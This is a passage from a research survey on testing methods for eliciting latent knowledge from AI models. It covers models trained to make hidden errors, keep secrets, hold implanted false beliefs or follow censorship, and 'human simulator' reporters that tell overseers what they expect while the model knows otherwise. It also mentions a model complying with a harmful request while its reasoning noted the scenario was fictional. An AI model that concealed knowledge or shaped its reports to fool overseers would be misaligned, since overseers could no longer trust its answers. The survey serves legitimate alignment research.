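| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | How far the reward favours agreement, and what the model is told about it | An overseer who does not know the answer |

The designs also differ in how well they establish that the model knew the answer. Hidden-passage debates do this best, because the model can read the story, and GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the text. The ceiling in the weak-to-strong experiments is less certain evidence, since training on correct answers can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew. Training a probe on a model whose weights stay fixed, as Roger and colleagues did for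 one of their ceilings, can add less new knowledge, but the model may still not use what the probe finds.

Even when the overseer doesn't know the answers, the people developing the method can see them. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times while improving them, though they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of that process. Roger and colleagues tuned their methods without the true labels for the untrusted examples, but used those labels to decide which methods to feature in the paper. Developers facing a real knowledge gap would have to choose a method before they could check it against the answers. A stricter test would have people who never see the answers choose a method, and would grade only that one.

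## Gaps made by training facts, secrets or errors into a model

Researchers can also create a gap by changing the model instead of the overseer. They train the model to make certain errors, keep a secret or believe an invented fact. Because they know what they tried to train into the model, they can grade attempts to uncover it. Someone who accepts the objection's second premise can still use this method, because it does not require a model that already knows more than people do. But training may not teach the model what the researchers intended, so they also have to show that the model has the knowledge.

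### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built an early set of such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained a separate copy of each of eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob.

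Bob's errors follow simple rules. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the eastern hemisphere. When checking a sum, he accepts it only if the first digit of the result is one too high. For example, he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations. They treated the easiest quarter of the questions as answerable by an overseer and the hardest quarter as unanswerable by her. They judged difficulty by features such as the size of the numbers or the population of the city. The main test was whether a probe trained on Alice's easy questions could find the right answers to Bob's hard ones.

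On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to write, so a probe could learn to read either. The two answers differ only on Bob's questions. This resembles the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the wrong target is the model's own output rather than a person's opinion.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hard questions, a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, and one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts scored 0.53. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79. The share of the gap it recovered was therefore

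(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

which comes to 75% with the unrounded scores. When the probes could also train on harder questions, the best method recovered 89%. CCS, the method that uses no labels, did worse than most of the probes trained with them.

This was good evidence that a model can still represent the truth while it writes something else, though part of the result is less surprising than it looks. To tell that Bob would accept 78, the model more or less has to work out that 23 + 45 is 68. The hemisphere questions are a better test, because applying Bob's rule to them doesn't require knowing a city's latitude. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on those questions, but only 49% on subtraction.

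Success also depended on which layer of the network the probe was applied to. In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the right answer, while in later layers they sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to write. Mallen and colleagues proposed using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on the trusted questions as it does at its best layer. An overseer could apply that rule without knowing the answers to any of the hard questions. But the researchers chose it partly by checking which layers' probes were right on Bob's questions, which an overseer who didn't know the answers could not do.

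They also tried to detect untruthful answers without finding the true ones. They recorded how the probes in all the layers behaved on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. With the best probes, this method ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. Bob's name alone does not explain this result, because the method did worse on the three sets of questions where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

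### What a good test model has to do

In their October 2026 paper, Finke and colleagues set out three criteria for a model used to test ELK methods.

- **Selectivity:** it withholds what it knows only where the overseer would also fail.
- **Robustness:** it keeps withholding under questioning.
- **Retention:** it still has the knowledge it withholds.

Quirky models do well on retention. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct answers to Bob's own questions, it recovered 98% of the gap, so the truth was almost as easy to read from the activations as in Alice's case. Quirky models do badly on selectivity because Bob also gets easy sums wrong. A human simulator would get those sums right, and any overseer who can do simple addition would notice the errors. Robustness hardly applies, because anyone can get the right answer by replacing Bob's name with Alice's.

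### Models that deny what they know

A model that keeps a secret comes closer to the second criterion. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to play a word game. Each copy gave hints about one word, such as "smile", but never said it or confirmed a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

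The researchers made ten attempts on each model. Asking directly for the secret word never worked, and cleverer questions got it from 17.5% of the models. The researchers also tried two methods of reading words from the models' activations. With one guess per attempt, each method found the secret word in 35% of the models. With five guesses, one method found it in 75% and the other in 55%.

The most successful approach was much simpler. A second language model read the hints and guessed the word, and it was right at least once for 95% of the models. The researchers took this to confirm that the models had learned their words, but they did not expect the approach to work on a model with a hidden objective. The result also shows that the models' secrets were poorly hidden, since anyone who played the game well could learn them.

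For the larger study in October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues kept the word game and added two other kinds of secret. One model received an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model had to follow the instruction without revealing it. The other model learned the user's gender from 500 examples in which the advice always suited a man, or always suited a woman.

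The researchers checked that each model had learned its secret by setting a task that required it.

- The word-game model could give hints about any word it chose. If it had learned its secret word, it should choose that one.
- The instruction model had to follow coded instructions it had not seen in training.
- The gender model had to choose between two answers to questions where the right choice depended on the user's gender.

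All three did much better than the original models and about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt. This is stronger evidence of latent knowledge than a successful probe, because it shows that the model uses the secret.

A smaller model then acted as the auditor and tried to find the secret. The auditor had 4 billion parameters in the word and gender tasks and 8 billion in the instruction task, for which the researchers chose a model that could not read Base64. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which made the gender task fairly easy, since a random guess is right half the time. In the instruction task, the auditor made five guesses and another model scored the closest one.

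When the models trained to keep secrets faced direct questions, the most effective methods used only text. These methods had the model continue a passage that someone else had begun, and the auditor then succeeded more than 90% of the time with both the instruction and the gender. Methods that read the model's activations also helped with those two secrets, but less. Almost every method failed on the word when used alone, though some combinations worked noticeably better.

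The researchers explain that the internal methods did less well here because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case there may be nothing in the activations to find. This should matter less for the SmartVault's predictor, which has to use what it has learned to make every forecast.

They also found a serious flaw in their first draft. They had trained the word and gender models only on conversations connected with the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it even when the secret was irrelevant. This made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers then mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations and reran the tests. Without that correction, they would have credited the methods with finding hidden knowledge when the methods were partly picking up a side effect of the training.

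The corrected models pass the retention test convincingly, but two of the three kinds fail on robustness. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person might get the secrets out just by talking with the model at length. They also suspect that secrets learned over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the network and harder to find.

### Facts from invented documents

A secret word has few consequences outside the game. Researchers have also trained models on documents describing a world in which some claim is true, to give them knowledge that affects how they reason about other things. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such documents, then trained another model on them as if they were ordinary training text. They reported that the method could insert all but the most implausible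 beliefs.

One of the invented facts is that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. If a model really believes this, ELK's direct translator reports the model's belief, 450°F, while the human simulator reports what people believe, 350°F. The human simulator is then correct and the direct translator wrong, the reverse of the usual ELK case, but an experimenter can still tell them apart because their answers differ.

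All of this depends on whether the model believes the fact or is only going along with it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a critique of the measures Wang and colleagues used, shows how hard that is to establish. Its author trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The trained model scored between 48% and 78% on the four main measures of belief, two of which used multiple-choice questions and two free answers. The original model, without this training, scored 100% on all four when told to pretend that the claim was true.

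A measure that gives full marks for pretending cannot show that a model believes something. The author therefore tested whether a model would act on a false belief when doing so could hurt somebody, using the claim that undiluted bleach is a good sports drink. A model that is only pretending to believe this should stop pretending and warn the user. The results did not match the author's prediction, and a commenter suggested that the model had not learned the claim properly. The author later saw another model, DeepSeek's R1, comply with a harmful request while its reasoning acknowledged that the situation was fictional, so the prospect of harm does not reliably stop a model from pretending.

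### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used stricter tests. They checked whether a model applies an implanted fact in situations only indirectly connected with it, defends the fact when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things it really knows. They implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time, using 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. For comparison, they gave the unchanged model the most convincing prompt they could find.

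Both versions used the facts widely. When they wrote software for a smart oven, they used the wrong baking temperature, and it also affected their estimates of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. So a version's use of a fact in new situations did not show whether it believed the fact or was playing along.

When the researchers told the models to ignore what they had been taught and reason from first principles, the model that had only been prompted often gave up the false fact, while the one trained on documents usually kept it. The trained model also kept it through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more time to reason made little difference. In one example, Qwen noted that 350°F is the common advice and still chose 450°F. It therefore had one belief about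 cakes and another about what people think, and an ELK experiment needs both.

How well this worked depended on how plausible the fact was. The model that learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false.

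Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on the models' internal activations, using 200 general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted facts. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe mostly classed the false fact as true and the real one as false. This isn't strong evidence of belief, because the probe gave much the same result for the model that had only been prompted, which abandoned the facts under pressure. The probe may therefore detect what a model is going along with at that moment. That would be a problem for ELK, because a model that goes along with its overseer's view behaves much like a human simulator.

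For a harder test, they put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained probes to separate false statements from true ones, including true statements the model had learned in the ordinary way, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. If a probe could still pick out an implanted falsehood, something in the activations distinguished that falsehood from real knowledge.

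| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe tell it from real knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every fact |
| An event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | For two facts out of five |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
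| A blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A "yes" does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have detected this difference. For the same reason, a method that finds implanted facts in an ELK experiment might be detecting traces of the documents rather than the model's belief.

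The facts that passed this test are also convenient for an experiment. Nothing the model has read contradicts an invented event from after its training data ends, and the overseer need not have heard of the event. Only the experimenters know what they taught the model. An overseer could look up whether Indonesia withdrew, so the experimenters would have to prevent that.

A real belief should also affect related beliefs and leave unrelated ones unchanged. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to test this in two small models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs moved too. The 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always change the related ones.

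### Looking for signs of disbelief

The newest measurements come from Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026). To avoid training a new model for every fact, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time stating the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt. They hoped the model would then believe any new fact that appeared there.

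An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on 100 facts and 86% for one trained on 10,000. But these new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model defended them less firmly when challenged than a model trained on a single fact defended that fact.

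To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers decoded the model's middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. A false fact in the prompt produced many of these words in the original model but few in the newly trained one, about as many as in a model trained on documents about that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the newly trained model is not treating the fact as false internally. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, since a model can learn to act as if it believes something. But a model could show no sign of disbelief without believing the fact, and a list of words may miss doubts that take another form.

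They also trained the model further by rewarding it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that those tests are harder to trust as a result, because the training aimed directly at the behaviour they measure.

Implanting a fact in a model can damage its other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional. The fictional ones included well-known inventions such as Hogwarts and newly made-up names such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, although their scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of its ability to tell them apart. If an ELK method fails on a model with one implanted fact, this general confusion about what is real may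 be the reason.

### Models that withhold what the public knows

Some companies have already trained their models to withhold knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models that Chinese developers had trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer questions on these subjects or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

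Another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote 80 questions on each of 12 such subjects. For the test, the researchers selected 90 questions that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered falsely but sometimes truthfully, and avoided those it always refused. The results are therefore better evidence of how to get past falsehoods than of how to get past refusals. The researchers also took more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention from an uncensored model's answers, and had another model check them.

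The clearest result came from a smaller Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Over ten answers to each question, it normally produced 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty about subjects unrelated to the censored ones, it produced 73%. The model must therefore have already known the extra facts, which nobody had deliberately implanted.

It is less clear why the training worked. Training on ordinary conversations, with no special emphasis on honesty, also made the answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods may interfere with the model's ability to hide information rather than make it more honest. An overseer might be happy with either, but a method that works by disrupting censorship would not help with a human simulator, which has no separate habit of concealment to disrupt.

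Having a secret-keeping model write the user's side of the conversation was one of the methods that revealed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. The same method made the censored models' answers less honest than they were with no special method. A ranking of methods on models with implanted secrets may therefore not hold even for other models that withhold information.

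Censored models fail the selectivity criterion because they withhold facts that an overseer can find in a library. Researchers could restore a gap by choosing an overseer who does not know those facts and is not allowed to look them up, as in the experiments that limit the overseer.

Casademunt and colleagues also found a way to detect falsehoods without using correct answers. They showed a censored model one of its own answers as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The model judged almost as well as an uncensored one. When they asked the 8-billion-parameter model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after true answers than after false ones. The researchers think lie detection may be "a surprisingly easy problem". That may be so for models that have learned to avoid certain subjects, but a human simulator would judge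 another model's answer as its overseer would. If that answer said the diamond was safe and the camera showed a diamond, the simulator would call the answer accurate.

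## Gaps taken from chess and Go engines

Chess and Go engines are attractive to researchers interested in superhuman knowledge because an engine trained by playing against itself may have learned things that no person has ever known, whereas an implanted fact is always one an experimenter already knew.

Much of this work uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore promising lines of play. The network started with random settings and learned only from games AlphaZero played against itself, without human games or labels. With search, AlphaZero plays better than any person.

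Engines also make experiments easier to run. An experimenter can grade a move by playing the game out or letting an engine search more deeply, so most questions about good moves are at level 4 (checkable only later or by machine). A weaker player without an engine can serve as the overseer who cannot check the answer.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players would recognise. They defined a concept as any rule that gives each position a number. For instance, one concept is 1 if a player has a pair of bishops and 0 otherwise, while another scores the mobility of a player's pieces. They took many concepts from the evaluation code of another engine, Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more themselves.

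They then trained probes to predict each concept from the activations in each of the network's 20 layers, at many points in a training run of one million steps. For concepts measured on a scale, they scored a probe by

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

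All of these concepts can be calculated from the board, so a successful probe might show only that the activations still contained the board's layout. The researchers therefore trained other probes on the raw description of the board. Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, which suggests that the network had done part of the calculation.

Many of the concepts became easier to predict starting at about 32,000 training steps, around the time that AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed rapidly. From 64,000 steps onward, probes in the second half of the network could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. AlphaZero's estimate of the result followed the count of pieces early in training, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run gave very similar results.

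Some concepts were hard or impossible to predict, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be because each probe could use only a few activations and so did badly on anything spread over many pieces. Other concepts were easiest to predict from an early layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

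In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read ideas such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift toward alien representations, which would be a case of ontology mismatch. Either of McGrath and colleagues' explanations would also fit the decline.

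McGrath and colleagues examined some of the probes' worst errors, 12 positions where a probe's prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because the engine's search will find it, but AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead. Although the predictions were wrong by Stockfish's scores, the probe had apparently picked up this difference between the engines.

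None of this involves a knowledge gap, because people wrote the rules that produced the labels. A probe trained on such labels can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead find something merely correlated with the concept.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. A later version of the work appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The ideas that determine the best move in such positions probably emerged late in training.

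For each position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects several others. The researchers looked for a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, that gave the selected line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values of 3 and 1 in the selected line and 1 and 2 in a rejected line. The weights 1 and 0 would work, because they give the selected line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1. The method favours lists in which most weights are zero. Each list is a candidate concept, found without anyone specifying the concept in advance.

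Many candidates applied to only one position or matched something players already knew, so the researchers filtered them in two stages.

The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI system. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

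The second stage tested novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own, and extracted the basic patterns of activation from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the two sets of patterns and calculated

novelty = (error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 175 of every 10,000 would have survived both stages.

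The novelty score measures what people know only indirectly. It shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but players might understand an idea and seldom reach a position where it matters. The teaching test has a more serious drawback for ELK, because it discards any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero can't learn from examples, and those concepts may include the knowledge that is hardest to pass on to an overseer.

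### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. They divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

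| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still have the better game. If Black's pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

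The improvement is promising, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only four people, and their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Given those rises and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

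The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, although the AI students had been compared with students trained on such positions. If a control group had improved as much, the likely explanation would be that players had got used to AlphaZero's style rather than learned particular concepts. Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves, though they think players of this strength do that anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

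They also found it hard to say what the grandmasters had learned. They could not state exactly what the examples of one concept had in common, and they had taught with moves instead of explanations because a generated explanation might be wrong. The experiment therefore suggests that people can absorb some of an engine's knowledge that has not been put into words, whereas the aim of ELK is to get answers in words.

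### Advice from players who may be lying

In *Deception Chess*, an experiment that members of the forum LessWrong ran in 2023, a weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. People stronger than both players advise the weak player in words, but some of these advisers are trying to make the player lose. The player needs good advice but may not be able to recognise it.

In the first game, a volunteer with one honest adviser and two dishonest ones played against Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. Someone outside the game randomly assigned the advisers' roles and told them privately. One of the dishonest advisers later recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers called terrible, and feeling that he couldn't back down from it. A clumsy lie can evidently fail even with a player who does not know the best move.

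The participants disagreed about how closely the rules should follow the real problem. One argued that the advisers should not use engines, because the player was supposed to judge reasons, and advisers with engines would recommend moves without understanding the reasons for them. Another worried that, given enough time, the advisers could play out the lines they disagreed about. A third pointed out that losing to a stronger opponent proves little, and suggested a weaker one, so that a loss would be better evidence that the deception had worked.

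Measuring how often dishonest advice succeeds would take many games, including some in which the same player has no advice and some in which every adviser is honest. The advisers can also contradict one another, as in a debate, and the dishonest ones lie on purpose, unlike a human simulator.

### An engine without a reporter

The reporters in Deception Chess can lie, but they have only human knowledge. AlphaZero's knowledge is superhuman, but it has no reporter and outputs only moves and a number. It learned to produce both from games and search, not from people's approval, so nothing in its training favours telling people what they already think.

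Researchers could add a reporter, a language model trained to answer questions about a position from AlphaZero's activations, using labels from club players on positions those players judge correctly. (Burns and colleagues also used chess puzzles to test training on a weaker player's labels, but their language models chose the moves themselves.) The researchers could then ask the reporter which side is better after the queen sacrifice. A club player who counts the pieces may think White has blundered, so a human simulator would answer that Black is better, while a direct translator would answer that White is.

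The engine would sometimes be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that unusual play can lead even superhuman Go programs into serious blunders. If an engine wrongly evaluates a position as winning for White, the direct translator will report that White is winning. This answer is false but still honest, because it matches the engine's evaluation. An experimenter who graded the reporter only by the result of the game would penalise it for the engine's error. To test honesty, the experimenter has to compare the reporter's answer with the engine's evaluation, and check that evaluation through further play or search.

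Even the engine's own evaluation is ambiguous, because AlphaZero's evaluation after searching can differ from its network's first estimate. If the search finds a winning sacrifice that the network missed, the complete system has identified it, but a probe on the network's activations in the position where the search began may not detect it. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, but Schut and colleagues also used the search, partly for this reason.

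The experimenter can grade the reporter precisely on who is winning only because AlphaZero already outputs the answer as a number. The reporter would be more useful for explaining why AlphaZero prefers a move, but the experimenter has no answer key for that. Hiding the number from the overseer still makes a fair test of whether a reporter copies the overseer's mistakes. However, that test does not show that the same reporter would explain the engine's reasons honestly.

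### Putting engine moves into words

Several papers from 2026 connect engines to language models. One of them, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describes QUEEN, a model that chooses a move and explains it. The paper compares its approach to a system that feeds the internal representations of a "silent chess expert" into a language model. That system resembles the SmartVault's reporter, but a language model given an engine's activations can still write the explanation a human commentator would write.

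The obvious way to check an explanation is to test whether it is true. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) splits a commentary into separate claims and tests as many as possible against the board and an engine, partly because language models are poor judges of chess commentary, with the same weaknesses as the models they judge. This method catches a commentator who describes a threat that isn't there, but not one who cites a real feature of the position that played no part in the engine's choice.

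*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps a player follow the engine's strategy. This test is close to how Schut and colleagues graded their grandmasters, and it rewards explanations that contain real information about good play. But a player might follow the strategy just as well with reasons that differ from the engine's.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) asks language models what one move achieves that another does not, then tests whether the ideas they mention separate good positions from bad ones more generally. With direct prompting, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. A new method raised these scores to 29.6% and 20.5%. According to the paper, the score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

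To test that, an experimenter would have to change the engine. If the explanation for a move is that Black's queen is in danger, the experimenter could alter the activations that seem to represent this danger and see whether the engine still chooses the move. McGrath and colleagues saw two difficulties with this kind of test. Chess concepts are entangled, so it is hard to change one without changing others. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real position produces, so the engine's next move might only be a result of damage to the engine.

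## Whether a manufactured gap recreates the real problem

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered using manufactured gaps to train a reporter rather than to grade one. If people watching the video could not tell what had happened but somebody else could, training on that person's labels would reward the direct translator for being right where the human simulator was wrong. The researchers worked through three sources of such labels, and for each one found a dishonest reporter that could still get a perfect score or a case where the labels ran out.

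### Better labels and the reporters that survive them

The simplest way to create the gap is for the operator to tamper with the camera herself, so that she knows which trick she used. A reporter that copies the observer is then marked wrong whenever the observer misses the trick. Another dishonest reporter, the idealised human simulator, avoids this penalty. It checks for every trick a person could think of and reports what a person would conclude from that search, so it finds the operator's trick because she had to think of it too.

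Sometimes her trick fools even the predictor, but then the direct translator also gives the wrong answer, so nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers only later, when the AI uses physics that no human knows and the idealised simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

Honest AI assistants could teach the operator some of that physics, and her tricks would then defeat a reporter that simulates someone with only today's knowledge. But a reporter could instead simulate a person who has learned the same physics. That reporter would fail only on knowledge that people and their assistants could not acquire within the training budget, such as what a future AlphaFold might learn about proteins.

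The third source is a speculative method called imitative generalisation. A computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the videos. People then adopt the new picture and use it to label the videos. In the worst case, the new picture has no diamonds or robbers in it, so people could predict every video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Better labels can't solve this problem, called ontology mismatch, until people work out how the new picture corresponds to the old one.

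### Which dishonest reporters an experiment can rule out

The experiments on manufactured gaps mostly use the true answers for grading, but the same dishonest reporters show how much a good grade proves.

When experimenters withhold information from the overseer, a reporter that scores well cannot be copying the overseer, but it may be answering as a well-informed person would. For example, a reporter that answers correctly about a story the judge has not read may be answering as someone who has read it would. Likewise, a careful programmer could find the missing diamond in the SmartVault written in Python. A large model that outperforms its smaller supervisor may also be answering as a well-informed person would, because it has read a great deal that such people wrote.

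Tests with quirky models and secret words have the same limit. A probe that gets Bob's sums right could be reading what a person who is good at arithmetic would say, even though it is not reading what the model is about to write. A second language model could usually guess the secret word from the hints, so a reporter could also pass by reasoning about the hints as a person would.

Implanted falsehoods can rule out more explanations of a reporter's answers. Suppose a model is trained on invented documents that give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. A reporter that answers 450°F is not simulating people in general, though it might be simulating whoever wrote those documents.

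The facts best suited to this test are the ones that models seem to store unusually. In the stricter test by Slocum and colleagues, the only implanted facts that passed as real knowledge were invented events. Anyone who had read the same false news would believe those events happened, so these facts can't rule out the idealised simulator.

Chess engines provide the hardest test, although none of these studies attached a reporter to one. Some of AlphaZero's moves were beyond grandmasters, so a reporter that explained such positions correctly would do better than unaided people. It might still be simulating a grandmaster who had studied with the engine, since the grandmasters improved after seeing AlphaZero's lines.

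### Penalties in place of labels

When better labels were not enough, Christiano and colleagues looked for features that a human simulator would have but a direct translator would not. Training could then penalise those features.

| What training penalises | Why this should hurt a human simulator | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator only needs to find each concept in the predictor | In a very large predictor, finding the concepts may be more complex than modelling a person |
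| Computation | It has to work out what a person would infer about the whole scene to answer one question | If the inferences in training are easy, its costs stay fixed while those of translation grow with the predictor |
| Use of the predictor's late results | It needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last | It can answer as soon as it is clear that people will be fooled |
| Compatibility with many predictors | It needs only the actions and the video, so it works with almost any predictor | It can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
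| Inconsistency between answers | It treats each video separately, so its answers may not fit together | It can learn to give answers that look consistent to people |

For example, a robber might tamper with the camera and steal the diamond an hour later. Once he has tampered with the camera, a dishonest reporter can tell that nobody will notice a theft, and so can report that the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

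Christiano and colleagues did not consider all these objections decisive. They thought penalties on computation and inconsistency might still work with well-chosen training data.

The penalties in the first two rows of the table can work on a small model and fail on a large one. Suppose describing how people draw conclusions takes a million symbols. Describing the translation takes 10,000 symbols for a small predictor, and ten times more each time the predictor grows. After one increase, the translation takes 100,000 symbols and a penalty on length still favours the honest reporter, but after three it takes ten million and the penalty favours the human simulator. An experimenter who tested only the two smallest predictors would see the penalty succeed both times.

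### The grading dilemma

Mallen and colleagues did not test their probes on questions that human experts cannot answer because, they wrote, "we would have no source of ground truth against which to measure progress." A critic can turn this into a dilemma. If an experimenter can grade the answers, then a human can find them, so the gap is not the one that makes ELK hard. If nobody can grade them, the experiment has no result.

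One reply is that whether anyone knows the truth makes no difference to the reporter unless the truth enters training. Suppose two laboratories train identical reporters on the same labels, and only one laboratory has the true answers to the hard questions. If it keeps those answers out of training, the two reporters will be the same.

Friedl and colleagues' definitions support this reply. They call a fact latent if it is hidden from whoever is asking the questions, even if others can observe it. In their weather example, no arrow in the causal diagram leads from the sunshine to the AI's reward, and adding a record of the sunshine held by someone outside the training process would not create one.

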